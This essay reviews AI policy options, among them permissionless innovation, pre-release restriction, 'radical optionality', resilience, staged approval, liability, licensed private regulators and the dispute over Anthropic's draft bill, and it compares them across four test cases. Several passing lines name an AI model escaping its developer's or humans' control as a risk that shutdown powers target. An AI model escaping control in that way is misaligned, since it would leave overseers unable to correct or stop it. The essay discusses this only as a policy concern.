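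Adam Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation", in which companies may release new technology without asking first, while the government enforces existing law and encourages voluntary standards. Supporters believe that nobody can predict harms well enough to write good rules in advance, and that governments rarely repeal bad ones.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026), an essay by two researchers at LawAI, rejects this position but gives good examples for it. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. The early internet did well with few rules. Winter and Bullock also think heavy regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing polluted air.

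One objection to having no new rules is that people who favor this usually assume, without saying so, that AI will stay fairly weak. Nobody defends a free market in nuclear weapons, and if AI turns out to have comparable military uses, governments will step in. A government that has not prepared will probably do so badly.

The suspension of Fable 5 showed that a government can act quickly once a danger is real, which a supporter of markets could cite as a reason to wait for harm before regulating. But the hurried order also cut off users officials had not meant to block. Waiting makes more sense for harm that builds slowly and leaves evidence, such as losses from bad financial advice, than for an attack that could be over before anyone responds.

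### Restrict until safety is shown

Supporters of restriction would require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, or even before building it. They argue that some harms are permanent and that the developer, who knows the model best, should carry the burden of proof. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

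Winter and Bullock argue that a ban can also do harm. A powerful AI system might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. No test can show that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, so strictly requiring proof of safety would amount to a ban.

Restriction can take milder forms, however. A government could require only the handful of companies at the frontier to provide evidence about a few specific dangers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

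In April Winter and Bullock also argued that sweeping restrictions, such as a moratorium on building data centres, had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That looks less certain now. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in November, and that 56 percent of respondents in one exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Democrats will not be able to override a presidential veto on their own, since they will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, as Lau and colleagues report.

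### Build knowledge and powers now and decide later

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the ability to regulate well, a position they call radical optionality. They start from four assumptions: AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, nobody knows what it will then be able to do, governments will have to oversee it because of its military uses, and building a competent regulator takes years.

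They want governments to collect confidential reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, help companies guard their weights and hire far more technical experts. Britain's AISI has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, CAISI, but they consider even AISI's funding far too low. They also suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model showing dangerous abilities in a test. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney supports the approach because it would be useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

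The approach is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of helping with so large a change would justify a measure's cost many times over. This test is too generous, because almost any programme could pass it. Expert staff are also scarcer than money, so a government that funds everything will assign some of its few experts to the wrong projects.

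A government could also keep gathering information and never act on it. If-then rules are a good solution, provided that legislators agree on the trigger in advance and someone outside the company checks whether it has occurred.

### Strengthen society's resilience

A government can make the misuse of AI less damaging instead of controlling the technology itself. Hospitals can keep offline backups, software firms can repair flaws faster, and health agencies can watch for new diseases and stockpile protective equipment. This approach mainly assumes that dangerous abilities will spread whatever regulators do. Anthropic (2026) devotes half of its *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal from June, to such measures. It warns that they take years to build and that nobody can set them up during a crisis.

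Resilience works even against a model whose weights a foreign developer has published. But defenders can be slow, as they were with the repairs in Project Glasswing. Some harms, such as losing control of a very capable system, may also be too large for any society to absorb.

A supporter of resilience can accept both points and still recommend it, since better backups do not prevent a government from also regulating developers. Funding is the harder problem, because a hospital that improves its security also protects its patients and suppliers, and so will usually spend less on it than society would want. Public money or minimum standards could correct this shortfall.

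### What preparation would cost companies

Winter and Bullock say their policies would place only "negligible burdens" on AI companies, which is fair for basic reporting. A rule proposed under President Biden would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and how they protected the models' weights. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. None of the AI companies that would have had to report objected to the basic idea.

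Audits cost more, so a size limit matters a great deal. The FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill in Congress, would require audits only of companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). If a yearly audit cost $10 million in fees and staff time, three audits would add 3 percent to the spending of a company at that threshold. A single audit would take half the budget of a start-up that spends $20 million a year.

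Inspectors also need access to companies' confidential information. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, but thezvi reports that neither has fully provided it, because protecting intellectual property makes this expensive and awkward.

Good security is the hardest burden to call negligible. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. It has moved dozens of technical employees to safety, security and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Winter and Bullock keep the burden light by making security standards voluntary. But they argue that a government cannot keep a dangerous model out of foreign hands if spies can steal the weights, so their plan depends on companies accepting this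 larger burden.

### Whether unused powers stay unused

Officials who gain a new power may look for reasons to use it. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their plan. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an apparent abuse of such powers.

The export controls on Fable 5 relied on powers that Congress had created for other purposes, which is further evidence that governments use the powers they are given. Expiry dates offer limited protection. Under US law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than 45 years.

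The Fable 5 controls also weaken the case against giving officials new powers, because officials acted even without a law on dangerous models. A narrow power with deadlines and a right of appeal would have been safer, as long as officials could not use their broader power to avoid its limits.

Collecting information is less open to abuse than shutting down a model, but some of Winter and Bullock's milder proposals also give agencies power. If an agency can redefine "frontier model", it can decide which companies have to obey the law. Winter and Bullock would limit the changes an agency can make and have elected politicians supervise it.

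### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

Disagreement about the power to block a model became public on 16 October, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

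The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same figures, so the main difference is whether the government needs a judge's approval before it can stop a company. Under that bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a full one. The company could then demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before the company had to stop anything.

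Other plans divide the power differently. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). OpenAI's June proposal would not let the evaluator block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes.

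Many safety advocates were angry with Anthropic over its draft bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that a court would have to weigh the harm to the developer, and that the draft seemed to take away the states' power to halt a model. LawAI's Charlie Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. According to *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi), he added that a weaker shutdown power might make sense to someone who did not trust the executive branch.

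David Sacks, who used to oversee AI policy at the White House, said by contrast that the draft's lower threshold for frontier models could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups (*Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов*, 2026). Anthropic's June framework did lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, but it covered only companies with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending, and few start-ups are that large.

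Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever does. He pointed out that the draft also let a court stop internal use. He promised to revise the sections on state laws and reconsider the risk thresholds, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

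The two bills would have changed how officials suspended Fable 5. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have had to put in writing their reasons, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. Under Anthropic's draft, they would have had to take their evidence to a judge, who would probably have wanted more than a verbal account. But neither bill would necessarily have prevented the order. Cimino said the draft left export controls in place, and the FRONTIER Act rules out the use of other federal powers only when the reason for acting is an imminent catastrophic risk.

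Letting an agency act first is the better rule for attacks that spread within hours, if a court reviews the order within days. Anthropic's framework had already suggested such a compromise in June, in which emergency measures could take effect at once and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days is a long time for a decision based on preliminary evidence, since the June controls did considerable damage in 18 days.

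By 30 November Anthropic's position had changed. Amodei's essay called for authorities to have the power to block training and internal use as well as release, through a clear procedure. He also wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, so that state laws would provide some protection if Congress wrote poor rules.

### Four cases for testing the instruments

A power to block a model is useful only if officials know about the model and can still stop it. Four cases show where this and other instruments fail:

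- A tutoring program makes students slightly worse at working alone, which nobody notices until millions have used it.
- A developer publishes the weights of a model that turns out to be good at hacking.
- A company uses a research agent in-house and never sells it.
- The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but a dangerous one needed only 3 × 10²⁵.

### Reporting duties and whistleblower protection

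Under one design, a developer tests its model, sends the results to an agency and reports serious incidents by a deadline. Winter and Bullock propose that companies publish harmless information for researchers to examine and send sensitive details only to the government. Whistleblower protection lets employees correct incomplete reports.

Existing whistleblower protection often covers only employees who report a broken law. Winter and Bullock note that in April a company could probably have released a model like Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking a law, so an employee who warned officials might have had no protection. US law already protects railway workers who report hazardous conditions. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would similarly protect workers who report substantial and specific dangers from AI.

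The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how large corporate frauds in the United States came to light. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in healthcare but only 14 percent elsewhere. Healthcare workers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, so the difference is better evidence for the effect of rewards than for the effect of protection from dismissal. Still, insiders reveal things that regulators miss, and this could matter most for the research agent, which has no customers to complain about it. Insiders could help less with the tutoring program, because the company's staff might not know about the harm.

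### Thresholds an agency can update

Legislators can write a threshold into a law or let an agency set it and review it regularly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier experiments. Winter and Bullock are right that changing the threshold by statute would have taken far longer than changing it by agency rule.

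The FRONTIER Act would let a new official in the Commerce Department raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. The official summary does not mention lowering them. Covering the model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would require a lower computing threshold, since better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. Anthropic's framework suggests a yearly review and, later, a threshold based on what models can do.

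A flexible threshold can also move in the wrong direction, as one did in banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how to treat banks with more than $100 billion. The Federal Reserve chose lighter rules for many of them, including Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in 2023. The failure was initially estimated to cost the deposit insurance fund $20 billion. An agency that can change a threshold should therefore have to publish its evidence for raising or lowering it.

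### Supervised trials

A company can apply to test a product on a limited number of customers in a supervised trial, called a regulatory sandbox. The regulator agrees on safeguards, may relax some rules, watches the results and decides what the company must do before a wider launch. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

Britain's financial regulator opened a sandbox in 2016. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that companies admitted to it raised about 15 percent more capital over the next two years than similar companies that had not yet joined. This shows that investors liked the scheme, but it doesn't show that the scheme made customers safer.

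A sandbox suits a model that its developer plans to publish, because the regulator can study a hosted version first. It would probably miss the harm from the tutoring program, because a trial with a few hundred students over three months is too small and too short to reveal a slight effect that takes years to appear. Sandboxes are also voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to apply.

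### Approval in stages

Under staged approval, a developer needs permission at each step. An AI agency could require it before a large training run, before internal use, before a limited release and before publication of the weights. The agency would base each decision on evidence from the previous stage.

Drug regulators work this way, requiring tests of a medicine on a few people before they allow larger trials. In the 2010s only about 8 percent of the drugs that entered human trials in the United States were eventually approved, though many of the others failed because they did not work or would not sell. Strict rules can also reduce the number of new drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman found that the number introduced each year fell by more than half after Congress tightened the rules in 1962, though other researchers attribute part of the fall to a shortage of easy discoveries.

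Amodei would add a stage that applies even to models that never reach customers. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. During that time, it may still use a model for safety and security research if it has found the model safe for internal use.

The wait would delay research by less than its full length, because researchers could keep working with the older model. Suppose the next model takes 180 days to develop with the older model's help. The table shows how long development would take if the new model made research 1.5 or 3 times as fast.

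| Waiting period | Total time if research is 1.5 times as fast | Total time if research is 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 60 days |
| 14 days | 125 days | 69 days |
| 60 days | 140 days | 100 days |
| 90 days | 150 days | 120 days |

If a company must wait 90 days before using a new model for research, its researchers finish half the work with the older model during the wait, and the new model does the rest in 60 or 30 days, depending on how much it speeds up research. The rule is well designed for an unknown trajectory because it causes little delay if models help only slightly and a longer one, with more time for checks, if they help a lot. But officials would need inspectors inside the company to know whether it had waited.

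### Limits on the most dangerous uses

A government can ban an act, such as using AI to design a biological weapon, no matter which model someone uses. This avoids having to define a frontier model, but officials still have to detect the act.

Such limits worked under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which Winter and Bullock cite as a successful government intervention. Governments phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, with exceptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers, and have ended about 99 percent of their use. The limits worked because a small number of companies made the chemicals, substitutes existed, and scientists could detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018, scientists noticed an unexpected rise in one banned chemical and later traced much of it to eastern China.

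Someone who runs a downloaded model at home leaves no such trace. A ban still gives police grounds to act if they find the person another way, and it lets a host close the account. The ban does not address the tutoring program, whose harm comes from ordinary use.

### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a market in regulation. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the skill to turn laws into technical tests, and that companies that write their own standards make choices that elected governments should make.

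In Hadfield and Clark's system, the government sets a required result, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that they can achieve it. Companies must hire a licensed regulator, which inspects them and penalises violations. The government checks the private regulators and can take away their licences. Hadfield and Clark expect competition between regulators to produce better tools, such as software that continuously samples a company's AI decisions. A private regulator could also serve clients in several countries by meeting each government's targets.

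Some results are easier to define than others. A Chinese technical standard requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. Regulators can check compliance by counting refusals, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether a research agent might escape human control.

A private regulator could also be lenient to please its clients. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

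This is strong evidence about who should choose the auditor. Anthropic's October draft would have let developers pay unlicensed evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Bullock warned that evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators, but each very large developer would still hire its own. Anthropic's June framework came closer to the Gujarat design by suggesting shared funding and random assignment.

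### Liability after harm

Under liability law, someone who is harmed can sue a company but must show that it caused the harm and, usually, that it was careless. The threat of damages gives companies a reason to guard even against dangers that no regulator has thought of. Amodei wants to keep this incentive, so that a company that followed every AI rule but failed to take reasonable care would still have to pay for the harm it caused.

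Workers' compensation, for example, makes employers pay for workplace injuries whether or not they were careless. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that US workplace deaths would rise by more than 20 percent without it. But employers see most workplace injuries and know whom they must pay, whereas each student in the tutoring case loses only a little and would struggle to prove the cause.

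Liability gives a company less incentive to prevent very large harms, because the company cannot lose more than it owns. If a company worth $10 billion risks causing $100 billion of damage, it faces only a tenth of the loss. Compulsory insurance could raise that share, but insurers have little experience on which to base a price. When a model's weights are published, victims may also be unable to find the person who used it. Suing the developer for all the damage could lead it to stop publishing weights, just as lawsuits drove suppliers of implant materials out of that market.

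### How the instruments perform in the four cases

| Instrument | Harm that appears only at scale | Published weights | Model never sold | Threshold that proves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and whistleblowing | Partial: a host can report patterns it notices | Useful before release, weak afterwards | Strong if the law covers internal use | Reports stop, but staff protection can continue |
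| Adjustable thresholds | Little help | Can bring a developer under the law before release | Strong if training or spending is the trigger | Strong if the agency can lower the figure |
| Supervised trials | Weak: too few users | Useful while the model is still hosted | Possible with inspectors on site | Useful for volunteers |
| Approval in stages | Partial: later stages reveal more | Strong before release, useless afterwards | Strong if approval begins with training | Misses models below the threshold |
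| Limits on dangerous uses | Weak: the use is legal | Ban still applies but is hard to enforce | Applies, but outsiders cannot see violations | Unaffected |
| Licensed private regulators | Good if they can sample real use | Useful before release, weak afterwards | Strong with continuous access | Miss models below the threshold |
| Liability after harm | Weak: small losses and unclear causes | Weak if the user is unknown | Weak until the harm reaches outsiders | Unaffected |

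The best protection against a wrong threshold is to have some rules that apply regardless of it. A government could reserve audits and staged approval for the largest developers but apply whistleblower protection, liability and bans on dangerous uses to everyone. A small company with a surprisingly capable model would then have some duties from the start, and regulators would have more time to correct the threshold.

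For published weights, resilience has to cover whatever regulators miss before release, including models from developers they cannot regulate. For the tutoring program, a regulator would do better to compare schools that use it with schools that do not, and to make sure schools can still stop using it.

Almost every instrument also needs an agency with enough skilled staff. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* argues that the bill does too little to set one up. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes a congressional discussion draft that would have given CAISI $100 million a year, about as much as Anthropic took in every 13 hours in the third quarter of 2026.
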